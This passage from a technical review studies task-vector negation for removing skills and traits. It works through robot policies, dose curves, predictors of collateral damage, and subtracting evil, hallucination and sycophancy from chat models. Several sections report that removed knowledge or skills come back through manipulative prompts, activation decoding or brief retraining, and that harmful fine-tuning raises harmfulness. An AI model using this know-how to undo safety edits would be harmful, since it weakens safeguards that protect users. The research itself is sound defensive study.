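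This comparison covers one target, one training run and one training budget per gradient method. Gradient ascent might have done better if the team had stopped it earlier, as partial gradient ascent did for Ilharco and colleagues.

### Several skills, other task suites and other limits

Subtracting more than one skill failed. For k skills, the team set λ = 1/√k, which keeps the total length of the change about the same because the vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the cross terms in the quadratic formula for damage were zero, the combined damage would equal the average damage of the single edits. But mean control success fell to 10% with two skills and to 0% with three or more. Either the edits made each other's damage worse or the changes were too large for the formula. Subtracting the drawer skill and then the wine bottle skill, each with λ = 1, reduced success on all four tested skills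 to zero. Making the vectors exactly perpendicular did not help. With λ = 1 all the skills were still destroyed, and with λ = 0.5 the target skills still succeeded in 15% to 40% of attempts.

The cosine between task vectors did not explain which controls survived. The team repeated the audit on four skills from each of three other LIBERO suites. Average cosines were nearly identical across all four suites, from 0.0132 to 0.0142, but average control success in the three added suites was 5.8%, 11.7% and 61.7%. Within the original ten-skill suite, a pair's cosine was also almost uncorrelated with the damage (−0.03 over 56 pairs). Every task in the 5.8% suite consists of picking up an object and putting it in a basket, so shared movements may be the cause of the low control success there, but Wang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

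The 61.7% average control retention is a misleading sign of safety because it is raised by two of the suite's four edits, which left their own target at 90% or more and barely affected the controls. The only edit that suppressed its target reduced all three controls to zero. An average of retention should exclude edits that failed to remove their target.

OpenVLA and π0.5, two policies with different designs, gave broadly similar results on the original suite. In both, subtraction suppressed every target the policy could perform well before, and average control success was 50.8% for OpenVLA and 54.6% for π0.5.

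A low loss on recorded demonstrations did not reliably indicate that a skill had survived. Along one path, subtracting the drawer vector raised the loss by 0.09 and left the wine bottle skill at 90%, while adding two vectors raised the loss by only 0.05 and reduced the same skill to zero.

The team lists several limits. All the tests took place in simulation, and the full ten-skill audit rests on a single training run per skill. Results can vary widely between runs. When the team retrained the drawer copy twice more, λ = 1 left the target at 70% success in one case and 5% in the other. The method also requires a fine-tuned copy for each skill. And with only 20 attempts, a policy that fails every one could still have a true success rate of up to 16%.

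### Reading a dose curve

A single value of λ gives one point on the trade-off. A dose curve plots accuracy on the target and the controls at many values, and its slope shows how much more the controls lose as more of the target is removed. Park and Cho provide an unusually long curve. Their main method makes an edit from one model usable in another. It measures how fine-tuning changed the match between pictures and class names in a source model, then calculates a change to the last layer of a second model that would have the same effect. That change is then subtracted from the second model. They tested 240 combinations of source, recipient and task. At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the target and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, a control. At λ = 1, it fell by 35.2 and 4.5 points.

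The useful measure is the marginal damage, the extra loss on the control divided by the extra loss on the target. In the first half of the edit, this is 1.0 / 23.0 = 0.04 CIFAR-100 points lost per point of removal. In the second half, it is (4.5 − 1.0) / (35.2 − 23.0) = 0.29, about seven times as much. The average at λ = 1 is 0.13, which understates the damage from the last points of removal.

When λ doubles, the control's loss grows by a factor of about 4.5, compared with 4 for quadratic growth. If the growth were quadratic and removal were proportional to λ, the control would lose three times as much per point removed in the second half as in the first. The actual increase is larger, mainly because removal slowed from 23.0 points in the first half to 12.2 in the second.

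Park and Cho tested a smaller set of 160 combinations up to λ = 4, and also tested edits whose source and recipient were the same model. The table gives the losses in points. Each marginal loss is relative to the row above, or to the unedited model for the first row.

| λ | Target, different models | CIFAR-100, different models | Marginal price | Target, same model | CIFAR-100, same model | Marginal price |
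|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 24.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 32.9 | 5.1 | 0.38 | 36.3 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 1.29 | 46.7 | 11.8 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 42.8 | 3.08 | 52.6 | 35.2 | 3.95 |

For edits between different models, once λ passes about 1.25, the edit lowers the score on the control task, CIFAR-100, by more points than it lowers the score on the skill it is meant to remove.

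Quadratic growth fits poorly over this longer range. Successive doublings of λ multiply the drop in CIFAR-100 accuracy by about 5.4, 3.6 and 2.4, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by 4 each time. Accuracy should follow a curve of this shape even if the underlying damage is smooth, because it changes little in response to early damage and cannot fall below zero later. The quadratic formula describes the model's loss, so accuracies from edits to a last layer, most of them carried over from another model, are only a loose check on it.

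Averages also hide differences between models. At λ = 1, OpenCLIP lost 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 with 27.6 points of removal, while EVA-CLIP lost 8.1 points with 38.2 points of removal. An engineer should therefore measure the curve on the model they plan to edit.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

A model's test score can fall even if it keeps the ability being tested. If a language model's arithmetic score collapses after an engineer subtracts a character trait, the model may no longer be able to add, or it may have started to refuse, ramble, or write "forty-two" where the grading program accepts only "42". Users are worse off in every case, but a format problem may need only a different instruction, whereas a lost ability needs retraining or a different edit.

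The easiest check is to read the edited model's failures. Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and the edited one answers 40, and 35 of the edited model's other replies are refusals or unreadable. The edited model has kept 50% of the original's score, but it was right on 40 of the 65 problems it answered, or 62%. That figure isn't a fair estimate of its ability either, because it may have refused the harder problems. A better test is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which doesn't require a written reply. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt can also get the model to answer in the expected format again.

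The same doubt applies to scores on the target concept, which can make removal look more complete than it is. Rinberg and colleagues found that the eight unlearning methods lowered accuracy much more on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the same topics. The methods had apparently suppressed particular wordings more than the knowledge behind them. Wang, Han and colleagues tried to recover removed knowledge by using manipulative prompts, decoding the model's internal activations and briefly retraining the model. The models' rankings on some common scores, including the word-overlap score Rouge-L, changed considerably after these attempts, so those scores are weak evidence of what a model still knows.

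In the robot audit, the team tried three rewordings of the instruction to open the middle drawer. The unedited policy succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts, and the edited policy failed every time. But after only 250 steps of retraining on the drawer task, the edited policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while the starting model, which had never learned the task, still succeeded in none. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably masked the skill rather than erasing it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the edited policy came from a model trained on all ten tasks, and its other skills may have given it a head start. The policy retrained without the drawer skill would have been a better comparison. Even so, anyone who releases the weights of an edited model should assume that others can restore the target.

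### A reporting checklist

Wang and colleagues propose a minimum report for each edit, covering the raw counts for the target and every control, the mean and worst retention, the data used to choose λ, and the cost of the edit. With the other precautions added, a report on a negation experiment should give:

- the target's score before and after the edit, with the number of trials, on reworded inputs as well as the original ones
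- every control's score before and after, marked as broad, adjacent or unrelated
- mean and worst retention, leaving out edits that failed to remove their target
- the chosen λ, the rule behind it, and confirmation that the final test used different data
- scores at several values of λ, including some below and above the chosen one
- the same scores for random edits of equal length, and for at least one other method at equal removal
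- refusals and unreadable answers, counted separately from wrong ones
- how quickly the target returns after a little retraining
- the data, computing time and fine-tuned copies that the edit required

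## Whether the damage can be predicted before the edit

The audit of ten robot skills took 2,000 simulated attempts at a single value of λ. Predicting the damage before the edit could avoid much of that work by showing which edits are too risky to try and which controls most need testing. Researchers have proposed several measures that might work, but most of the evidence for them comes from merging models or from other unlearning methods.

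### Cosine similarity

The cosine between two task vectors is the cheapest candidate. The argument for it is that a task vector is safe to subtract if it is nearly perpendicular to the control's. To see what this assumes, take a control B and suppose that fine-tuning on B has reached a minimum of its loss. Near that point the loss is roughly quadratic, with curvature H_B. Subtracting λτ_A from the pretrained model then changes B's loss by

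λ τ_AᵀH_Bτ_B + ½λ² τ_AᵀH_Bτ_A

If the curvature has the same value M in every direction, this becomes

M (λ τ_A · τ_B + ½λ²‖τ_A‖²)

The cosine affects only the first term. When the vectors are perpendicular, that term is zero but the second-order term remains, so the argument works only if the second-order term is small. The argument also assumes even curvature. If the curvature is uneven, τ_AᵀH_Bτ_B can be large even when the vectors are perpendicular.

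Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove a bound on this damage. Let C be an upper limit on the squared length of the task vectors, M a limit on the curvature of B's loss near its fine-tuned copy, and ε the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors. For λ between 0 and 1,

L_B(θ_pre − λτ_A) − L_B(θ_pre) ≤ MC(3/2 + ε)

The proof starts from the difference between the edited model and the copy fine-tuned on B, which is λτ_A + τ_B. Its squared length is at most C + 2εC + C, so the edited model's loss is at most MC(1 + ε) above the copy's. The proof then adds MC/2 to allow for the difference between the copy and the pretrained model.

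Perpendicular vectors lower this bound only modestly, from 5/2 MC when ε is 1 to 3/2 MC when ε is 0. Zeng and colleagues conclude that negation does little harm to other tasks because C is small after fine-tuning. In their CLIP models, the task vectors were only 0.3% to 0.7% as long as the pretrained weights. But a vector can be short compared with the whole model and still have a large effect. Zeng and colleagues illustrate a similar bound for merging with M = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.2. With those values the negation bound is 6.8, or 6 if the vectors are exactly perpendicular. A classifier that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 labels has a loss of 6.9, so a model could lose almost all of the ability and still satisfy the bound. The bound is also the same for every λ up to 1, so it cannot help in choosing a coefficient.

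Real damage can be far below a worst-case bound. Merging experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest that it depends on both similarity and distance. Among vectors of similar length, those from other digit-reading tasks raised the loss on handwritten digits more than those from less similar tasks. But when half of the mixture came from a second pretrained model, average accuracy fell from 71% to between 60% and 62%, even though the cosines between the two groups of vectors were very low. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large distance between the two pretrained models. They did not run equivalent tests for negation.

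Cosine similarity is also unavailable for many of the most important controls. A language model learns grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge together in pretraining, so the difference between its random starting weights and its pretrained weights combines them all, and none has a separate task vector. Fine-tuning a copy on more grammatical text does not produce a useful task vector for grammar, because a model that is already good at grammar barely changes. The resulting τ_B is close to zero, so the first term in the formula above vanishes, and the remaining damage, ½λ² τ_AᵀH_Bτ_A, does not depend on the cosine.

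Cosines have predicted measured losses poorly in tests. Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation when they merged pairs of language models, and the robot audit found almost no correlation under negation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test of merging in *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026), with 190 pairs of image tasks and five merging methods. They computed 28 measures for each pair, including cosines, subspace overlaps and comparisons of activations and gradients. No single measure predicted the merged model's accuracy well enough, so they fitted a weighted sum of all 28. They tested this sum by repeatedly holding out every pair that involved one task and fitting the weights on the rest.

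The weighted sums had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the merged models' accuracy, and so accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation. Gradient alignment measures, which use a few examples to compare the weight changes that two tasks require, were the most consistent predictors. However, the best weights depended on the merging method and the model. The five most useful measures overlapped by only 64% on average, and some measures predicted higher accuracy with one method but lower accuracy with another. If a forecast does not carry over from one way of adding task vectors to another, there is little reason to trust it for subtraction without a new test.

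### The product of the task vector and the Jacobian

A better-founded measure uses the quantity τ · J(x), the approximate change in the model's output on input x when an engineer adds the task vector. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, average its squared size over the inputs of two tasks and call the result τJp:

τJp = ½ ( E‖τ_A · J(x_B)‖² + E‖τ_B · J(x_A)‖² )

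Here x_A and x_B are inputs from the two tasks, and J is the Jacobian at the pretrained weights. Only the first half matters for subtracting A, since the second describes what B's vector would do to A. Checking the first half requires the target's task vector and some unlabeled inputs from the control. It doesn't require a task vector for the control, so it works when the control is an ability learned in pretraining.

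The earlier model with two weights shows how τJp differs from cosine similarity. Subtracting A's vector damaged B there, even though the cosine was zero. The squared product is 1 for A's vector on both of B's inputs and 0 for B's vector on A's input, so the two halves of τJp correctly predict that subtracting A's vector damages B and subtracting B's vector doesn't damage A. The full τJp is the average of the halves, 0.5, which doesn't show the direction of the damage.

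Yoshida and colleagues relate the cosine to τJp by considering the case where fine-tuning on B is a single gradient step. τ_B would then combine the gradients J(x_B), each weighted by how the loss responds to the output on that input. The cosine would therefore contain a weighted sum of the products τ_A · J(x_B), in which terms with opposite signs can cancel. τJp prevents this cancellation by squaring each product before averaging.

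Among the eight image tasks tested on CLIP, satellite photographs and house numbers had the highest τJp of any pair in the smallest model, at 10.3. The cosine between their task vectors was only 0.035, compared with 0.122 for house numbers and handwritten digits. Neither the low cosine nor the content of the pictures suggests a conflict, but Yoshida and colleagues report particularly severe interference when they merged the two tasks. After 100 steps of further training with a penalty on τJp, the merged model kept more than 99% of the separate models' accuracy.

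### How good the evidence for τJp is

Theory and experiment both support a causal link. Under the Jacobian criterion, a nonzero product τ · J(x) in a linearised model is the interference itself. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether reducing the product would reduce interference in practice. They penalised ‖τ · J(x)‖² during fine-tuning for inputs from the other tasks, and the merged models became more accurate. With eight tasks and a tuned coefficient, the smallest CLIP model kept 97.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 85.0% for linearised models without the penalty.

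Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between τJp and accuracy after merging was −0.80, −0.84 and −0.61 for three sizes of CLIP. These figures probably overstate how well τJp ranks pairs, because they appear to pool models trained with and without the penalty, and the penalised models have both much lower τJp and higher accuracy. Pooling would therefore produce some correlation even if τJp could not rank the pairs within either group.

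τJp values are not comparable between models. For pairs of different tasks without the penalty, τJp ranged from 4.1 to 10.3 in the smallest CLIP model and from 8.2 to 19.5 in the largest. The higher values should mean more interference in the largest model, but it kept 92.8% of its accuracy when all eight tasks were merged, against 85.0% for the smallest. An engineer can use τJp to compare controls within one model but can't use a threshold taken from another.

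The team tested the penalty on negation but did not test the forecast there. They used the same eight CLIP targets and ImageNet control as Ilharco and colleagues. The table gives averages for the smallest model, first with a tuned λ and then with λ = 1. The unedited model scored 47.3% on the targets.

| Fine-tuning method | Target, tuned λ (%) | ImageNet, tuned λ (%) | Target, λ = 1 (%) | ImageNet, λ = 1 (%) |
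|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 60.7 | 10.9 | 44.7 |
| Linearised | 11.8 | 60.6 | 6.3 | 57.2 |
| Linearised with penalty | 6.7 | 60.8 | 11.8 | 62.5 |

At nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, the penalised vectors removed the most. The penalty may also have made the vectors shorter, which would explain why they removed less than the other linearised vectors at λ = 1. But length cannot explain the result with a tuned λ, because a larger coefficient compensates for shorter vectors.

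The effect on GPT-2 Small was even larger. Subtracting an ordinary toxicity vector with λ = 1 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.4 to 95.7, and subtracting a linearised vector raised it to 66.7. The penalised vector raised it only to 30.7 and reduced the share of toxic passages from 1.3% to 0.5%. The other two vectors reduced that share to zero, so part of their damage came from a stronger edit. With a tuned λ, the penalised vector reduced the share to 0.4% at a perplexity of 29.9, while the ordinary vector reduced it only to 1.1% at 29.7.

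In the CLIP experiments, the inputs used for the penalty included ImageNet pictures. The results therefore show that training can protect a control that the engineer has listed in advance, but they provide little evidence about abilities that nobody thought to include. τJp has the same limit as a forecast, because it covers only the inputs an engineer supplies.

All of these correlations come from linearised models, which take two to three times as long to run as ordinary ones. In an ordinary network, τJp describes only the start of the edit. Yoshida and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

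### Overlapping representations

An engineer could measure representation overlap before any fine-tuning, because it requires only the original model and some examples, whereas both measures so far require a task vector for the target. Overlap predicts the damage in linear regression, where Dolgova and Stich prove that gradient ascent on one example, x_f, causes excess loss on another, x_q, that scales with (x_f · x_q)². The gradient in a linear model is the input, so this is the same squared product as in τJp. In a deep network, overlapping final-layer activations determine only part of that product, because the edit also changes earlier layers.

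Zhao and colleagues ran the earliest broad test, using their Entanglement Score. They kept an image classifier fixed and chose forget sets of 3,000 pictures whose embeddings overlapped with those of the retained pictures to a low, medium or high degree. Every unlearning method did worse on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap one, and methods that assign false labels to the forgotten pictures did especially badly. But the team selected the pictures by their distance from the average embedding, so the sets may also have differed in other ways, such as how typical the pictures were.

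Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the data fixed and changing the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia articles. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the target. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment were the adjacent controls, and everything else was the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, the team used selective gradient masking, a training method that directs what a model learns from chosen texts into chosen weights. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only these weights changed. The team switched these weights off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles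 trained the whole network in the usual way. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

More masking made the representations of biology more distinct from those of the other subjects on all three of the team's measures. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fell into two clusters. As a check, the team also compared the retain set with the adjacent subjects, which masking was not meant to separate. Their representations moved apart too, but only a quarter to a third as much as those of biology and the retain set.

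The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology articles, with more weight on words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from where they started.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers the model's activations on biology articles towards random directions and holds them in place on the retain set.

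At the same level of removal, the model without masking lost about 4 times as much on the retain set as the most separated models under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularization the ratio was only about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. Damage did not strictly follow separation under RMU either, where the model with 20% masking did about as well as the well-separated ones.

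Adjacent subjects are a harder test because none of the methods protected them through training. Under weighted gradient ascent, the model without masking again lost about 4 times as much as the separated models. Under weight divergence regularization, the average losses followed the expected order, but their error ranges overlapped. The losses under RMU showed no clear order, and Wybitul and colleagues suggest that RMU affected adjacent subjects too little to rank the models.

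This is the best evidence that overlapping representations cause collateral damage, though the team acknowledges that masking may have changed other properties of the models. The most obvious such property is localization, since masking concentrates biology in a few weights. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from separate representations and how much from localization.

This experiment is weaker evidence for a forecast. None of its three methods is negation, and unlike negation, all three either train on the retain set or limit how much the model changes on it. The experiment also compares models, while an engineer usually has one model and wants to know which of its abilities will suffer. Because the overlap scores are not comparable between pairs of subjects, a higher score for chemistry than for medicine would not show that removing biology would harm chemistry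 more. In image models, an alternative measure, the overlap coefficient κ, can be compared between concepts.

### Forecasts from text

Su and colleagues tried to predict damage mainly from the texts, without access to the model's gradients. For each pair of a forget set and a control set, they computed 80 features describing the two sets and how they relate. They trained three kinds of regression model on these features to predict ρ, the ratio of the control's damage to the target's. The most useful features were those that compared the two sets, such as the distance between their average embeddings and the ratios of their lengths and vocabularies.

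For a Llama model and gradient ascent, the forecasts explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in ρ for a subject absent from the regression models' training data. The typical error was 0.06 to 0.07. That is accurate enough to rank controls by risk, although some of the accuracy may come from the easy distinction between texts on the same subject and texts on different ones. A random forest explained the most variation in cross-validation (82%) but the least on the new subject (57%).

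Su and colleagues' forecast takes little compute once the regression is trained, but training it required the results of 90 unlearning runs. The regression applies to one model and one unlearning method. A version for negation might need dozens of task vectors, and nobody has yet tested whether the same features would work.

The way the training text arranged the facts is a simpler warning sign, and there is direct evidence for it on negation. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned language models on facts about invented people, then used either negation or gradient ascent to remove some of the facts. They kept the facts and the targets the same and changed only the wording. They scored each method by the area under its curve of removal against retention, where 0.5 means the model loses the targets and the other facts at the same rate.

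Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text contained a single fact. They fell close to 0.5 when paragraphs mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, except in one case involving gradient ascent, so negation removed almost nothing selectively. Results improved when each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence, and when the target was a whole paragraph rather than single facts within it.

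Selective removal was also harder when the model had trained on several paraphrases of the facts to be removed, and easier when it had trained on several paraphrases of the facts to be kept. Paraphrasing both sets improved removal overall. Wu and colleagues suspect that models store facts learned from the same passage in a correlated way, but they did not test this.

An engineer who fine-tuned a model on known documents could use these findings to spot risky removals. The findings are harder to apply to knowledge from pretraining, because outsiders rarely know how the pretraining texts combined the facts, and because Wu and colleagues tested only knowledge from fine-tuning.

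### What an engineer can forecast today

The table compares the main candidate predictors. It includes output correlation because Li and colleagues' experiment, in which output correlation ranked the two other books correctly, used negation.

| Predictor | What it requires | Evidence | Tested as a forecast for negation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Task vectors for target and control | Weak or inconsistent in merging, almost no correlation in robot policies | Yes, and it failed |
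| Weighted sum of 28 measures | Both task vectors, a few examples and results from earlier merges | Correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 in merging, with weights that vary by method | No |
| τJp, one-sided | The target's task vector and unlabelled control inputs | The two-sided version correlated with merging losses in linearised CLIP | No, only as a training penalty |
| Output correlation | Fine-tuned copies for both tasks and test inputs | Correct order for two controls, but poor estimates of the losses | Yes, on very few tasks |
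| Representation overlap | The original model and example inputs | Less damage in models with more separate representations | No |
| Text features | Both sets of texts and about 90 earlier unlearning runs | 57% to 71% of variation explained for a new subject | No |
| Arrangement of training text | Knowledge of the training documents | Selective removal nearly failed when facts shared a paragraph | Yes, for facts learned in fine-tuning |

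Before building a task vector, an engineer can reasonably guess that the controls most at risk are those close to the target in subject or learned from the same passages. This guess can miss conflicts like the one between satellite photographs and house numbers, so the tests should also include controls that seem unrelated to the target.

Once the task vector exists, the edit is quick to make and easy to undo, so the damage can be measured directly instead of forecast. Computing τ · J(x) amounts to applying a tiny fraction of the vector and measuring how the outputs change, so it saves little over testing the full edit on the same inputs. The forecast is most useful when a full test is expensive, as with robots, or when the control has inputs but no correct answers to score against.

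Engineers cannot yet use any of these measures to predict how much of a control will survive, or at which λ it will fail. For a language model, the safest use of a forecast is to decide what to test first, and a low predicted risk is not a good reason to skip a test.

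## Subtracting harmful traits from language models

A developer of a chat model might want to subtract malice, flattery or the habit of inventing facts. These traits are broader than a single book or robot skill, and early attempts to subtract harmfulness as a whole went badly. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of several models on harmful questions and answers, then subtracted the resulting task vectors. The share of harmful questions to which Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers fell from 57% to 35%, but the perplexity of its answers to ordinary questions rose from 19.8 to 72.2. For the larger Llama-2-13B, the share fell from 55.5% to 37%, and perplexity rose only from 19.5 to 26.4.

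*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested the same edit on two chat models with five sets of harmful requests. In nine of the ten combinations, plain subtraction made the model comply slightly more often. For example, Llama 2's compliance on one set rose from 19.8% to 21.7%. Subtracting only the largest entries of the vector lowered compliance in all ten. Subtracting the small entries may have disturbed weights that the models use to refuse, which would be collateral damage to safety.

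### Three ways to build a trait vector

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues give the most detailed comparison so far in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026). They subtracted three traits from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they wrote 20 questions and ten system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), five demanding the trait and five demanding its opposite. Each model answered every question ten times under each system prompt, and another language model filtered out answers that were incoherent or did not fit the prompt.

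To get the plain task vector, τ₊ = θ₊ − θ, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on the answers that show the trait. The copy may also learn features of these answers that are unrelated to the trait, such as their typical length.

*Contrastive weight steering*, a method from Fierro and Roger, tries to cancel such habits. It fine-tunes a second copy on the opposite answers and uses the difference between the two copies, θ₊ − θ₋. If a weight rises by 0.05 in the first copy and by 0.02 in the second, the entry is +0.03. This difference equals τ₊ − τ₋, so subtracting it gives

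θ_edited = θ − λτ₊ + λτ₋

The edit therefore pushes the model away from the trait and towards the copy trained on its opposite. Perin and colleagues trained these copies only briefly and used large coefficients, 4 to 6 for Llama and 10 to 18 for Qwen.

The team's own *training-free* vectors need no fine-tuned copy, so they are not task vectors in the strict sense. At each chosen layer, the team averages the activations over the answers with the trait, subtracts the average over the opposite answers, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction s. They then edit the layer's weight matrix W:

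W_edited = W − λ s qᵀ, with q = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

Here μ is the layer's average input, and σᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and input directions of W. The edit changes the output for an input x by −λ(q · x)s. The signs in q ensure that q · μ is never negative, so the edit moves the output for the average input away from the trait. Suppose W has singular values 3 and 1 along the two input axes, and μ = (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1) and q · μ = 7. An input of (1, 3) gives q · x = 0, so the edit doesn't change its output. The matrix s qᵀ has the same overall size as W, so λ = 0.03, the value for hallucination in Llama, changes each edited matrix by 3% of its size.

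The team chose the settings for every method by *adding* the trait. They took the strongest edit whose answers scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, then reversed its sign. They didn't tune any method's coefficient for removal, so the results don't show the best trade-off each method could reach.

### An edit that spared MMLU and wiped out arithmetic

To test removal, the team asked the edited models the questions under the five system prompts that demand the trait. A language model then scored the answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Without such prompts, the unedited Llama scored 0 for evil, 3.6 for sycophancy and 17.0 for hallucination, so the test mainly measures how well an edit suppresses the trait when a prompt demands it. The controls were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Each cell in the table gives the trait score, then MMLU accuracy, then GSM8K accuracy.

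| Model and trait | No edit | Plain task vector | Contrastive weight steering | Training-free vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 8.6 / 67.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 68.4 / 77.2 | 0.5 / 68.3 / 76.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 26.0 / 67.4 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 64.2 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 68.5 / 78.5 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 32.3 / 67.0 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 68.0 / 77.6 | 14.6 / 68.4 / 77.0 |
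| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 24.5 / 71.7 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 70.9 / 15.7 | 0.2 / 71.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 33.7 / 71.9 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 71.4 / 74.6 | 0.1 / 69.7 / 72.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 10.5 / 71.7 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 71.4 / 80.4 | 3.1 / 71.7 / 78.7 |

Contrastive weight steering removed more of every trait than the plain task vector did, but in two of the six cases it ruined the model's arithmetic. In the worse case, subtracting hallucination from Llama, the trait score fell from 97.5 to 3.3 and arithmetic accuracy fell from 77.1% to 0.3%, or about four correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. MMLU fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, which is 94% of the original score, or 91% after allowing for guessing, so an engineer who checked only MMLU would probably have approved the edit.

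The plain task vector did far less damage in the same case, leaving arithmetic at 75.6%, but it also removed less of the trait, whose score remained at 26.0. Contrastive weight steering might have given a similar result with a smaller coefficient. The training-free vector lowered the trait score to 1.9 with no loss of arithmetic, so hallucination could be suppressed in this model without the damage.

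Perin and colleagues don't explain the collapse, and their scores don't show whether Llama could no longer calculate, no longer used the format that the grading program requires, or was no longer willing to answer. MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, while GSM8K requires a worked solution, so an edit that disrupts longer writing would hurt GSM8K more. There is some sign of this in Llama's answers to the hallucination questions, whose coherence fell from 90.7 to 65.2, but only to 87.2 with the plain task vector.

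Reluctance to commit to an answer is also a plausible cause, because the edit adds six times the task vector of a copy trained to avoid making things up. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *adding* the hallucination vector, which pushes the other way, also lowered the arithmetic score, to 36.1%. It lowered MMLU by 5.0 points, compared with 4.1 for subtraction. The quadratic term in the damage formula would produce similar losses in both directions.

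In Qwen, subtracting the evil vector left the arithmetic score at 15.7%, although coherence barely changed. Subtracting the hallucination vector as well brought arithmetic back up to 54.2%, and the evil score stayed at zero. The hallucination vector came from answers to questions about hallucination, not from arithmetic examples, so the first edit had probably suppressed much of the arithmetic ability without erasing it. Llama showed no such recovery, and every combination that included its hallucination vector scored below 2% on arithmetic.

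### Several traits at once

Edits that do little damage separately can do a lot of damage when combined. Subtracting one plain task vector from Llama lowered its arithmetic score by between 0.4 and 1.5 points. Subtracting all three lowered it by 44 points, about 14 times the sum of the separate losses. The combination was also less effective against hallucination, leaving a score of 44.7 instead of 26.0. On Qwen, the same combination lowered the arithmetic score by only 4.5 points, but the coherence of its answers to the evil questions fell from 89.4 to 43.2.

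The training-free vectors combined better but still did some damage. With all three traits subtracted, Llama scored 79.2% on arithmetic, but its coherence on the sycophancy questions fell from 89.5 to 61.1. Qwen's arithmetic score fell to 69.6%.

Subtracting the vector for one trait also weakened other traits. Subtracting only hallucination from Qwen cut its evil score from 69.9 to 0.02 and its sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. These extra reductions may be useful for safety, but they also suggest that the vector encodes something broader than hallucination, possibly a willingness to play whatever role the system prompt assigns. If so, the edit might also make the model worse at harmless role-play, such as voicing a villain in a story, but the paper does not test this.

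### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

If safety occupied its own set of directions in a model's weights, an engineer could edit those directions and leave everything else alone. Some defences, such as Safe LoRA, rely on this idea when they filter a fine-tuning update to keep a model safe. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

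They built candidate safety subspaces from two weight updates. One was the difference between a developer's base model and its aligned version, trained to be helpful and harmless. The other came from fine-tuning the base model on safe answers only. For each weight matrix, the k strongest directions of the update span the subspace, and a projection splits any later update into the part inside it and the part outside it.

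In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. They measured usefulness by GSM8K accuracy and harmfulness by a score from 1 to 5 assigned by another language model. The subspace did not contain a larger share of the harmful updates than of the useful ones. Its directions affected both kinds of behaviour more than random directions did. For Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. With half of the alignment directions, the scores reached 26% and 2.61, compared with 25% and 2.09 for the same number of random directions.

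Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour alike. In this example, however, the alignment directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for random directions, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50%. The difference between alignment and random directions was larger for harm, but the accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points, which is too coarse to support a firm conclusion.

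The second experiment comes closer to removing a harmful trait. The team fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then projected out the alignment directions. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, fine-tuning had raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. Both scores fell as the team removed more directions. Removing alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random ones, but lowered accuracy more.

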